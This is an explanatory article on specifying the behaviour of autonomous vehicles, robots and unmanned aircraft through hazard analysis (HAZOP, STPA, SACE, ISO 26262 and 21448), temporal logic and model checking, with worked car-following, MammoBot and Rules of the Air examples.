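# Specifying the behaviour of autonomous systems through hazard analysis and formal behavioural models

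## What it means to specify an autonomous system's behaviour

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions without direct human control, such as a driverless car or an insulin pump that sets its own dose. A specification describes what such a system should do, so that engineers can build it and check it against that description. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes a specification as a precise expression of what is "required, preferred, and prohibited".

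Many machines run by themselves without being autonomous in this sense. Under the University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for safety engineers, a kettle that switches itself off would count as merely automatic. The word "autonomous" fits better when the environment is open, there are very many options and the correct interpretation of the situation is uncertain, as on a public road.

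### What the operator used to supply

Instructions written for people leave gaps, which people mostly don't notice because they fill them in themselves. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) describes a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Engineers can give that requirement to a synthesiser, a program that tries to construct a controller to meet it. If the specification omits how walls behave, the synthesiser has to allow for walls that move and strike the robot, so it reports that no controller can comply. The engineers then have to add the assumption that walls stand still, which a forklift driver would not need to be told.

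Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that designers of conventional systems often rely on a human operator to handle whatever the designers failed to foresee. An autonomous system has no such operator. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that an attentive operator also enforces the limits of use, for instance by refusing to drive on when the snow gets too heavy.

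In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) define a semantic gap as the difference between what designers implicitly intend and what they explicitly write down. They attribute it to surroundings too complex and changeable to describe in full, to the complexity of the system itself, and to giving the system decisions that once required human interpretation. They argue that the specification for a car with no backup driver must define what the car does in every situation, including those where no completely safe option remains.

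Engineers narrow this task by defining an operating domain, the conditions in which the system should work by itself, such as road types, speeds and weather. Hawkins and colleagues note that listing "walls" in an office robot's domain is too coarse, because some sensors cannot detect translucent ones. Conditions can also change while a system is operating. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its driverless taxi service in the city in November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets in a storm and caused traffic jams. The specification must therefore also cover what the car does at the edge of its domain and beyond it.

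### Broken parts and bad decisions

A car can hurt someone because a part breaks, or because it makes a bad decision while every part works. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, use "functional safety" to mean protection against hardware failures and software bugs, and "nominal safety" to mean the soundness of the car's decisions when hardware and software run without error. They write that the most functionally safe vehicle in the world "can still crash into everyone and ...". Burton and colleagues note that ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers only hazards caused by malfunction.

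An autonomous system can cause trouble without any component failing, as Waymo's cars appear to have done during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that traffic lights went dark and cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog, causing delays that added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. The rule was prudent for one car at one junction but caused problems when a whole fleet followed it in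 a blackout. This is the company's own account, but it mentions no failed component in the cars.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. Driving two metres behind a lorry at motorway speed is a hazard, and the crash that follows if the lorry brakes is the accident. Hawkins and colleagues break the hazards of autonomous systems down into hazardous scenarios, each of which combines an operating situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision. For example, a car approaches a roundabout, a cyclist is on it to the right, and the car enters.

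Analysts find these scenarios by comparing what is true with what the system takes to be true, called its belief state, and considering every option open to the system. This reveals cases that a list of breakdowns would miss. A robot may hit an obstacle that it never detected, or detect the obstacle and carry on. A car may stop for a cyclist who isn't there, and the driver behind may run into it. A safety requirement then specifies the behaviour that the system must show to prevent or reduce a hazard.

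Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification says what people want. According to Waymo's account, the cars behaved in the blackout much as their designers had intended, so verification alone would probably have found little wrong. The fault was in the specification, which validation is meant to check.

### A little formal language

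A behavioural model is a precise description of a system's states and of what moves it from one to another. The simplest kind is a state machine. Here is one for a car that follows another along a single lane, an example simple enough to carry through every step of the method:

| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| following | braking | the gap becomes too short |
| braking | following | the gap is safe again |
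| braking | stopped | the speed reaches zero |
| stopped | following | the car in front moves off |

The table fixes what the car can do. To express what it should do, engineers often use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. In its most common form, a formula is true or false of a whole run of the machine, from the start onwards, and three operators cover most needs:

- **Always**, written □. The formula □ ¬collision, where ¬ stands for "not", reads: at no point in the run does the car hit the one in front.
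- **Eventually**, written ◇. The formula ◇ arrived reads: at some point the car reaches its destination. It sets no deadline.
- **Until**, written U. The formula braking U (safe or stopped) reads: the car brakes until the gap is safe again or the car stands still. The logical "until" is stricter than the everyday word, because the event after it must really happen.

Engineers can nest the operators, as in the response pattern □(P → ◇Q), which means that whenever P happens, Q eventually follows. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern as very common. Some versions of the logic add time limits, so that ◇≤2 means "within two seconds".

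Robotics researchers usually pair state machines with temporal logic. The survey *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) counts 65 papers that use a state-based model of the robot and express its required properties in temporal logic. Of these, 58 used model checking, in which a program searches the model's reachable states for any violation of those properties.

### The car that never moves

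If the specification were only □ ¬collision, a car that stayed in "stopped" forever would satisfy it, provided nothing hit the car. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) describes a logical version of this problem. If the driving policy is "false", no behaviour complies with it, so it is trivially true that every complying behaviour is safe. A specification that requires only progress is just as easy to satisfy. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives the example of a controller that heads for its goal at full speed and ignores every obstacle.

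A usable specification needs both safety and liveness properties. Computer scientists call a property of the form "nothing bad happens" a safety property, and one of the form "something good eventually happens" a liveness property. For a car, the smallest sensible combination is (□ ¬collision) and (◇ arrived), meaning that the car never collides and eventually arrives. Sogokon and colleagues stress that this meaning of "safety" is narrower than the engineer's. Engineers count braking in time as a matter of safety, even though it requires something to happen.

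The progress half of a specification is harder to write. No car can guarantee ◇ arrived if other traffic may block the road indefinitely, so *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* suggests a compromise in which the robot either reaches its goal or has made a reasonable effort to. A progress requirement can also be too weak. A policy that moved one car at a time through a whole town could pass a formal test of liveness. According to *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, the right constraints have to come from experience or simulation because no formal process yields them.

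The two halves also conflict. Abeywickrama and colleagues imagine a driverless car at a market square where people wander across the road. The safest choice is to wait until the way is completely clear, which may take hours, while creeping forward gets the car through at some added risk. Stopping can also create a hazard. In their analysis of a robot with an object in its path, Hawkins and colleagues mark "stop and wait" as a possible obstruction hazard, and the stalled taxis in San Francisco support that assessment.

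### Once through the method

The **hazard** is that the car is too close to the one in front to stop in time if that one brakes hard. This hazard is obvious. To find less obvious ones, engineers use systematic methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which they look for unsafe commands and interactions as well as broken parts.

Hawkins and colleagues give a requirement for this case, which is that the car must keep enough distance to react in time if the car in front suddenly brakes. A human driver could follow that as written, but for a computer "enough" has to be quantified.

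**Formal rule.** Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replace "enough" with a minimum distance, which they calculate from both cars' speeds, a response time and assumed limits on braking and acceleration. The obvious formula is then □(gap ≥ minimum), but for traffic it is too strong. The minimum grows as soon as the car in front slows down, so a gap that was long enough a moment ago can become too short through no fault of the car behind. Their rule therefore governs the response. With ρ for the response time, its core comes out in temporal logic as

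□(too close → ◇≤ρ (braking U (safe or stopped)))

The specification requires the car to start braking within a response time of ρ seconds whenever the gap is too short, and to keep braking until the gap is safe or the car has stopped. Braking means slowing at no less than a set rate. A separate clause caps the car's acceleration during the response time.

**Behavioural model.** The state machine in the table will do, with the response time added to the step from "following" to "braking".

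We check whether every run of the machine satisfies the rule and whether the rule prevents collisions. The rule does not prevent all of them. Suppose the response time is one second, the maximum acceleration is 2 metres per second squared and the braking is 4. Two cars are standing in a queue, one metre apart. The car in front rolls forward 30 centimetres and stops. Under the last row of the table, the car behind may now set off. It accelerates for the permitted second, covering one metre, and then needs another half metre to brake to a stop. It needs 1.5 metres in total but has only 1.3, so it hits the car in front even though it obeyed the formula.

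Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues fix this flaw by adding a clause that forbids a car from starting to drive when it is standing too close to the one in front. In the table, the last condition becomes "the gap is safe". They can then prove by induction that the car never hits the one in front, because every period when the gap is too short ends without contact, either in a safe gap or at a standstill. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof that this model is free of collisions, carried out in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

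The proof assumes that the car in front never reverses or brakes harder than a set maximum. A higher maximum is more cautious, but if it allowed for the car in front stopping instantly, the car behind would have to treat every vehicle ahead as a stationary object, and normal traffic would be impossible. Choosing the maximum is part of validation, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to do it. The proof also covers only the model. If the real car misjudges the gap, or brakes worse on a wet road than the model assumes, it can still hit the car in front even though the theorem holds.

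### Where a specification should come from

In car following, the hazard is easy to see and the requirement can be written as arithmetic. For most behaviour neither is true, and engineers disagree about where to begin. Some start from hazards. The University of York's *Defining required behaviour* proposes identifying the hazards first, then the behaviour that could cause them, then the requirements that prevent it. Others start from existing rules, arguing that traffic law and the rules of the air already describe how a competent driver or pilot behaves. Some researchers combine hazards and rules in a single behavioural model, for example by generating statecharts, a richer kind of state machine, from the results of a hazard analysis. Other engineers doubt that anyone can write a full specification for an open road. They would set safety goals and require a safety case, which is a structured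 argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

These views differ on four questions. The first is whether any analysis can be complete enough to find the hazards that matter. The second is whether a rule keeps its meaning when someone turns "sufficient distance" or "reasonable care" into a formula. The third is whether a correct specification can control a system that learned its behaviour from data and whose neural networks, as Sogokon and colleagues observe, typically have no specification of their own. The fourth is whether a method developed for cars and aircraft transfers to software agents, which have no braking distance or lane.

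## Deriving requirements from what can go wrong

Engineers who start from hazards hold that each requirement should be justified by the harm it prevents, and that a reader should be able to trace one back to the other. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses bracketed numbers for this. It begins with a list of losses, meaning anything a stakeholder would find unacceptable, such as L-1 for death or injury and L-4 for a failed mission. It then marks each hazard with the numbers of the losses it can lead to, and each constraint on the system with the numbers of the hazards it prevents.

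The brackets help when someone wants to change the design. A team that wants its car to follow more closely can look up which hazard the current gap prevents and what losses that hazard could cause. If nobody can name a hazard behind a requirement, the team has grounds for dropping it. Teams often can't tell why a clause copied from an older product is there.

If the analysts count a failed mission as a loss, they need requirements for moving as well as for stopping, so a car that never moves would not meet the specification.

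Existing rules can fail to prevent a hazard even when everybody follows them. In *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, Downes and Chung simulated an uncrewed aircraft and a second, simpler one on conflicting courses, both following the Rules of the Air. In one encounter, both aircraft manoeuvred legally and still passed within about 449 feet (137 metres) of each other, close enough to count as unsafe. In another, with a slightly different starting bearing, an emergency layer overrode the rules and turned the uncrewed aircraft away, and the closest approach was about 1,788 feet. The simulation was two-dimensional and encoded only four rules, on right of way, converging, meeting head-on and overtaking, so it doesn't show whether the full Rules of the Air are adequate. An engineer who started from the hazard would have specified the required separation first, then checked whether the rules ensure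 it.

### Guide words

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, in the 1960s. A team goes through a design piece by piece and applies a fixed list of guide words to each piece. For a pipe, "more" means too much flow and "reverse" means liquid flowing backwards. The team works out whether each deviation could happen, what would cause it, what would follow and whether the design already guards against it. The list is meant to help the team think of failures they haven't seen before.

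In a car, the pieces are usually functions. Suppose the function is "measure the gap to the car in front" and the true gap is 20 metres:

| Guide word | Deviation | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| No | There is no reading | The car carries on as if the road were clear |
| More | The reading is 35 metres | The car closes up until it is too near to stop |
| Less | The reading is 8 metres | The car brakes for no reason and the driver behind runs into it |
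| Other than | The reading is for a car in the next lane | The car follows the wrong vehicle |
| Intermittent | The reading drops out every few seconds | The car alternates between braking and speeding up |
| Erroneous but credible | The reading is 24 metres | The car follows a little too closely and no check raises an alarm |

Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding the last two guide words for autonomous systems. The older words also need reinterpreting. For a component that detects objects, Hawkins and colleagues take "more" to mean detecting several objects where there is one, and "part of" to mean detecting only part of an object.

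### Grading the risk

A HAZOP team ends up with a list of deviations, and needs some way to decide which matter most. ISO 26262 prescribes one for malfunctions in road vehicles. Engineers combine a hazard that a malfunction could cause with a driving situation, call the combination a hazardous event, and grade it on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
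- **Exposure** runs from E0, a situation so unlikely that engineers can disregard it, to E4, one that comes up on almost every drive.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3, according to how hard it is for the driver or other people involved to avert the harm.

The three grades determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, with D the most demanding. Adding up their digits gives the same level as the standard's table: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. A hazardous event with a lower total, or a zero on any scale, needs no level. For each event with a level, the engineers write a safety goal, a top-level safety requirement. The level determines how rigorously they must develop and test whatever fulfils that goal.

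If a cruise control fails to brake for a slower car on a motorway, an analyst might grade the event S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. An attentive driver can usually brake in time, which suggests C2 for controllability. These grades add up to 9, which corresponds to level C. In a car with no driver, nobody can step in, so controllability becomes C3 and the same malfunction rates level D.

ISO 26262 grades only hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise from an incomplete specification, a sensor or algorithm that isn't good enough for the conditions, or foreseeable misuse. For example, a radar that is working properly may pick up a strong reflection from a steel bridge and cause the car to brake hard on an empty road.

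Engineers applying ISO 21448 look for such triggering conditions. They sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They address the known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or narrowing the operating domain. They search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and test driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A more reliable radar of the same type would not help at the bridge, so the remedy is often a new or better requirement.

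Neither standard requires engineers to use a particular method for finding hazards. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 suggests brainstorming, checklists, field studies and failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each component can fail and trace the consequences. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Hawkins, a safety researcher at York, judges that none of these has proved particularly effective for automated driving, mainly because there are so many driving situations to consider. Practitioners most commonly use HAZOP and STPA instead.

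Hawkins has reservations about both HAZOP and STPA. There is little guidance on how to adapt HAZOP's guide words to automated driving or how to include the driving situation in the analysis. A HAZOP can also focus too much on component detail. In a 2018 study of a lane-centring system for the US road safety agency, Becker and colleagues applied seven guide words to each of 24 functions and identified 113 hazardous malfunctions. Most of the difficulty with STPA is in its final step.

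### STPA on the following car

Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a control problem. They hold that an accident happens when a system's commands fail to keep it within its constraints, whether or not anything is broken. Their analysis has four steps.

**Step one is to name the losses and hazards.** For the following car, three losses will do: people are killed or injured (L-1), a vehicle is damaged (L-2), or the passenger doesn't get there (L-3). Leveson and Thomas want a short list of hazards, usually no more than seven to ten, each describing a state of the whole system. "Brake failure" is therefore a cause of a hazard and not a hazard itself. They also ban the word "unsafe" from the list, since the list is supposed to define it. Two hazards cover most of the example:

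- H-1: The car is too close to the vehicle in front to stop in time if that vehicle brakes hard [L-1, L-2].
- H-2: The car slows sharply or stands still in moving traffic without need [L-1, L-2, L-3].

Inverting a hazard gives a constraint. H-1 becomes SC-1, which requires the car to keep a gap long enough to stop in. Leveson and Thomas also write constraints for cases where the hazard has already occurred. Under SC-2, if the gap becomes too short, the car must detect this and restore the gap before contact. The braking rule of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues has the same form as SC-2, since it allows for a short gap as long as the car responds.

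**Step two is to draw the control structure.** This diagram shows which parts of the system can command which others, with commands running downwards and feedback running upwards. In the following car, the driving computer commands the brakes and the motor, and receives the gap, the closing speed and the car's own speed. Inside the computer, the diagram shows an algorithm for choosing commands and a "process model", Leveson and Thomas's name for the belief state.

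Analysts work backwards from each controller's responsibilities to the feedback it needs. The computer is responsible for braking when the gap is too short, so it must correctly determine whether the gap is too short. That depends on both cars' speeds and on how well the car can brake, which depends on the road surface. The feedback listed above includes nothing about the road surface, and an analyst would notice the missing arrow before anyone had built the system.

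**Step three is to find the unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst looks for contexts in which omitting it, giving it, mistiming it or applying it for the wrong length of time leads to a hazard. Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* that nobody would put a command in the design if it were unsafe in every context.

| | "Brake" | "Accelerate" |
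|---|---|---|
| Not given | The gap is too short and the computer does not brake [H-1] | The road ahead is clear and the car stays put in moving traffic [H-2] |
| Given when it leads to a hazard | The computer brakes hard with nothing ahead and a lorry close behind [H-2] | The computer sets off when the car is standing too close to the one in front [H-1] |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer brakes later than the response time allows [H-1] | The car joins a motorway and speeds up too late to match the traffic [H-2] |
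| Stopped too soon or held too long | The computer releases the brakes before the gap is safe [H-1], or brakes to a standstill after it is safe [H-2] | The computer keeps accelerating after the car in front has slowed [H-1] |

In the first version of the state machine, the car in the queue rolled into the one ahead because it could set off when too close. Filling in the cell for that hazard is easier when one already knows the answer, but the table does at least contain the cell. Each entry specifies a command and its context, so it is already close to a logical formula.

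Working through a whole column keeps the analyst from fixing one hazard in a way that creates another. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose software prevented pilots from activating the thrust reversers in flight, where they would be dangerous. The software detected landing partly from the weight on the wheels and how fast they were turning. On a very wet runway the wheels skimmed across the water, so the software did not detect the landing and kept the reversers locked, and the aircraft ran off the end.

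**Step four is to write loss scenarios,** which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. Elizebeth and colleagues distinguish scenarios in which the controller gives an unsafe command from those in which it gives the right command but something prevents it from being carried out properly. A controller often gives an unsafe command because it holds a false belief. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded, and whose computer received a touchdown signal. The computer's belief state changed to "on the ground", it switched off the engines in the air, and the lander crashed. Leveson and Thomas identify the craft as the Mars Polar Lander and say it was 40 metres up when the engines were switched off. Engineers expected the false signals from the legs, but the software requirements did not mention them.

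The following car's radar might lose the vehicle ahead on a bend. The computer's belief state then becomes "road clear", so it doesn't brake. A requirement to prevent this could be that the car must treat a vehicle that disappears from view as still there until another sensor confirms that the lane is empty. In another scenario, the computer brakes on time, but the road is icy and the car hardly slows. This leads to a requirement that the car estimate the road's grip and lengthen the minimum gap when grip is low.

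Hawkins calls the search for causes the most challenging step, because it depends heavily on the analysts' knowledge and experience, and says no systematic method exists for it. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) has since proposed a formal structure for scenarios, meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers check a set of scenarios for gaps.

STPA can produce hundreds of requirements. Elizebeth and colleagues analysed electric air taxi flights between London Heliport and Silverstone, together with the organisations around them, and found 317 unsafe control actions. STPA does not grade risk, so they added their own grading, based on the severity of the loss, the controller's place in the hierarchy and expert judgement. They took only the 110 highest-ranked actions through the last step, but still identified 377 causal factors and 432 requirements. After removing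 duplicates and ranking again, they had 124 high-priority requirements, of which 56 addressed gaps in existing aviation regulations, policies or procedures. Those 56 requirements are a decent argument for starting from hazards, although the analysts themselves decided what counted as a gap.

### Crossing the truth with the belief

Hawkins and colleagues build their method, SACE, around the decisions a system has to make. They issued version 1.1 in July 2026. The method starts with a description of the operating domain. A coarse description hides differences that matter, as with the translucent walls, but one that is too fine produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

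The analysts then split each operating scenario into steps. Some steps are questions with a yes or no answer, such as whether there is an object in the robot's path. Others are decision points, where the system has to choose. At each decision point, the analysts compare truth with belief for every available option. For a robot that may have an object in its path, the result looks like this:

| Option | Object there, robot aware of it | Object there, robot unaware | No object, and robot believes none |
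|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on at the same speed | Collision | Collision | Safe |
| Carry on more slowly | Collision, less severe | Collision, less severe | |
| Change path | Safe | Not possible | |
| Stop and wait | Possible obstruction | Possible obstruction | |

Hawkins and colleagues print only an extract, which is why three cells are empty. The extract also omits the case where the robot registers an object that isn't there. The robot might then swerve into someone or block a corridor needlessly, so a full table needs a column for that case too. The entry "safe" for changing path is correct only if the new path is clear, which the robot could also get wrong.

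The table distinguishes bad decisions from inaccurate information about the world. A robot that keeps moving at full speed towards an object needs a better decision rule if it detected the object, and better sensing if it didn't. An insulin pump can also make a bad decision, by correctly registering a rise in the patient's blood sugar but leaving the dose unchanged.

Yet the analysts leave out the belief state when they write up the hazardous scenario. Both robots come under the same entry, in which an object is in the path and the robot maintains its speed and direction. Hawkins and colleagues treat beliefs as possible causes of a failure and keep them out of the statement of what must not happen. STPA makes much the same division, with the command and its context in step three and the false belief in step four. This division means that a requirement about the robot's behaviour stays valid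 if someone replaces the camera.

The analysts can also grade each outcome by severity. Hitting a standing adult might cause a bruise, while hitting a small child might break bones. A wet floor could make either injury worse because the robot brakes less well.

### The safe operating concept

The engineers use the hazardous scenarios to write what Hawkins and colleagues call a safe operating concept. It defines "sufficiently safe", lists the safety requirements that reduce the risk from each hazardous scenario to that level and, where necessary, sets restrictions for abnormal conditions.

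The definition is the weakest part. Hawkins and colleagues take it as given, and they illustrate the difficulty with a public consultation by the UK Law Commission in which none of three proposed safety standards for a driverless car won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver.

The requirements describe behaviour that someone could observe from outside. The rule about keeping enough distance applies to the car as a whole and does not mention the brakes. Engineers derive requirements for the brakes later, once they have a design. To keep the sentences clear, Hawkins and colleagues recommend a set of templates in which a keyword signals when the requirement applies. Here they are with the following car filled in:

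- **No keyword**, for what must always hold: The car shall measure the gap to any vehicle in front.
- **When**, for a triggering event: When the gap becomes too short, the car shall start braking within the response time.
- **If ... then**, for a fault or other unwanted event: If the radar fails, then the car shall increase its following distance.
- **While**, for as long as a state lasts: While the gap is too short, the car shall not set off from a standstill.
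- **Where**, for systems with an optional feature: Where the car has a tow bar, the car shall allow for the weight of a trailer in its minimum gap.

Engineers can combine the keywords, for example to require a robot to sound a warning *when* a person is present *while* it is moving. The "when" template has the same form as the response pattern in temporal logic, which makes the later translation easier.

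A template standardises the grammar of a requirement but does not define its words. Hawkins and colleagues give the example that an insulin pump's alarms shall not "unnecessarily distract or disturb" intensive care nurses from other tasks. Two hospitals could disagree about whether a given pump meets this well-formed requirement. Hawkins and colleagues recommend defining such terms in project dictionaries or formal lists of concepts.

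A requirement that is reasonable for a system that is working properly can be dangerous after a fault. Engineers may therefore define a reduced operating domain, which adds limits to the normal one. If a passenger shuttle loses its long-range sensors, it may use its short-range ones to continue at low speed and take its passengers somewhere safe. Engineers can also restrict what the system does by itself. In emergency roadworks, a car might slow down but continue to drive itself, keep its speed but only hold its lane while a human does the rest, or apply both restrictions.

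Engineers look for hazards again as they add detail to the design, because components introduce hazards of their own. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a shuttle whose cameras work poorly in strong, low sunlight, so that it may drive too close to the footpath. The engineers could not have written a requirement about this before choosing the cameras. They then change the design, add a requirement or narrow the operating domain, and repeat the analysis in case the change has introduced a new hazard.

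### A robot that supports patients during an X-ray

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies both families of technique to one machine, a prototype called MammoBot. Its two arms hold up patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast screening, which radiographers can't do because of the radiation. Many robot safety rules aim to limit or avoid contact with people, but MammoBot has to hold a patient in an uncomfortable position to be useful.

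The team first mapped the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with experience of limited mobility. This produced a flow chart with eight main stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient, and an initial set of 19 requirements. They then went through the chart with SHARD, a HAZOP-related method for computer-based systems that uses five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. For instance, "early" at the release stage means that the arms relax before the patient is stable, and "commission" at the X-ray stage means an unintended exposure.

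The STPA was limited to actions by the radiographer and the patient, since SHARD had already covered technical faults. It identified 35 unsafe control actions, such as approving a movement without checking its safety margins, or a patient moving away before the arms have returned to rest. It also listed seven common errors that could occur at any stage, including misreading the robot's status and trusting the automation too much.

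The team refined all 19 requirements and added eight. The original set required the robot to respond to the radiographer's commands in under a second. The analysts saw that a fast response could be a problem when they considered commands that come too early. The robot must now confirm that the system has initialised, the posture is valid and the patient is ready before it carries out a command, and the one-second limit applies from that confirmation. One of the new requirements keeps the X-ray locked until the patient is stable and has agreed, the arms are still and the radiographer has confirmed.

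Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many of the hazards come from mistimed actions and misread states while every component is working. Some of that is expected, because they applied STPA only to human actions. But the SHARD tables, which also cover the machinery, list many steps that happen too soon or too late as well.

The tracing is looser than Leveson and Thomas would want. For each changed requirement, the summary table gives the technique behind it but not the particular deviation or unsafe action, so a later engineer would have to search the appendices for the reason. The analysis also relies on a modelled procedure and expert opinion, and the team presents the requirements as a starting point for verification and trials with users. Some are not yet exact enough to verify. For example, after a patient moves, the robot must wait for a "minimum stabilisation period" before it plans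 another movement or allows an X-ray, but the requirement does not say how long that is.

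## Turning rules written for people into exact rules

A machine cannot apply a "minimum stabilisation period" until someone specifies how long it is. Laws and codes of practice contain many phrases like this, yet many engineers would rather start from these documents than from a hazard analysis.

Designers of autonomous systems have good reason to start from the rules people already follow. When two aircraft meet head-on, both pilots turn right. A hazard analysis can establish that the aircraft must turn but not which way, because turning left would work just as well if everybody did it. The rule is valuable because other pilots know it and count on it. An aircraft whose behaviour was designed from first principles might turn left for sensible reasons and hit someone who was following the rule. Drivers depend on one another in the same way at every junction. Lawmakers have also decided in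 public how much risk to accept so that people can travel, a decision that a company's analysts would otherwise make in private.

In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff treat traffic rules as the requirements for a driverless car. They argue that the car cannot be held responsible for a collision if its makers have proved that it always obeys these rules. A court might disagree, since the proof would cover only the engineers' interpretation of the rules.

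UK guidance requires unmanned aircraft to meet "at least the same safety and operational standards as manned aircraft", as Webster, Fisher and colleagues note in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The maker of a manned aircraft doesn't have to certify the pilot, who holds a licence, but the maker of an unmanned one has to show that its software makes the decisions a licensed pilot should make. The Rules of the Air are the obvious source for those decisions.

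Rules written for people are hard to make exact because lawmakers leave them vague on purpose. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues explain in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence. An autonomous car records the traffic around it, so engineers can check its behaviour against much more exact rules.

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, divide the translation into two jobs. Codification puts a sentence into logic but leaves terms such as "safe distance" undefined. Concretisation replaces each vague term with a measurable condition. Maierhofer and colleagues work in four steps:

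1. Collect everything that bears on the rule, including court decisions and lawyers' advice.
2. Write the rule out again in exact everyday language, with a separate version for each kind of situation.
3. Define reusable building blocks, such as "in the same lane".
4. Assemble the blocks into a formula in temporal logic.

The second step is there for the lawyers, who can't be expected to object to a formula but can object to a sentence.

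### Three Rules of the Air

The Rules of the Air that Webster and colleagues used run to about 15,000 words. They chose three rules:

- Two aircraft that approach head-on, with a danger of collision, must each turn right.
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

They looked for clear, unambiguous rules and left out those that depend on specific heights and distances. They also put off rules that involve likelihood or another pilot's intentions. Their results therefore cover the easier rules in the document.

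The first and third rules are simple to codify. The first becomes □(object approaching → direction is right), and the third becomes □(taxiing → clearance received). The second can conflict with the first, because an aircraft that is about to turn left near an aerodrome may meet another one head-on. Webster and colleagues wrote it as

□((changing heading and near aerodrome and ¬told otherwise and ¬object approaching) → ¬direction is right)

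The formal rule adds a condition that is not in the original wording, "¬object approaching", so that avoiding a collision comes first. "Told otherwise" covers several things, including ground signals, the pattern of traffic and an air traffic controller's instructions.

They then built a behavioural model of the aircraft, in which an "Executive" makes the decisions. A sensor unit warns the Executive of approaching objects, a navigation manager sends it requests to change heading, and air traffic control grants or refuses clearance. Warnings and navigation requests can arrive at any moment, so the model checker has to consider every possible order. The model contains no airframe, weather or distances. It satisfied all three rules, and each check took milliseconds.

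A second version used a programming language in which an agent has beliefs, goals and plans. It had 44 plans, and checking one rule took minutes or hours. To test whether the check could catch a programming error, Webster and colleagues planted one that removed the priority of avoidance over navigation. The model checker found the error, which made the aircraft begin to turn right to avoid the other one and then turn left again to get back on course.

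In this version the formulas describe beliefs. Whenever the Executive believes that an object is approaching, it must also believe that it is heading right. An aircraft that never notices an approaching object therefore satisfies the rule. In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues tested a simpler model with a sensor that detects 95% of approaching aircraft. The aircraft responded correctly on only 87% of the paths through the model. The figure is probably lower than 95% because a flight can include several encounters, and one miss breaks an "always" rule. The report also has a stray "not" in the belief version of the taxiing rule, which reverses its meaning, so even specialists can make mistakes when formalising three short rules.

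Following the rule literally is sometimes dangerous. If the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, its pilot is probably about to turn left, and an aircraft that obeyed the rule and turned right would move into its path. Webster and colleagues gave the agent extra plans for this case and rewrote the formula. The agent now turns left if the other aircraft is going left, and right if the other is going right or its intention is unclear. They see no real conflict with the Rules of the Air, because pilots interpret the rules with "airmanship", meaning a good pilot's judgement. That seems right, but the engineers had to supply the exception, and they found it by asking how obeying the rule could cause a crash, which is in effect hazard analysis.

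### What "endangered" means

Under the German road traffic code, a driver may move into the left lane to overtake, but "no following road user shall be endangered". Rizaldi and colleagues turn this into a formula as follows:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Legal text | During the move to the left lane, "no following road user shall be endangered" |
| Concretised condition | From the moment the car touches the lane divider until it is wholly in the left lane, the gap to the vehicle behind in that lane is a safe distance |
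| Formula | □(beginning to overtake → safe distance to the rear) |

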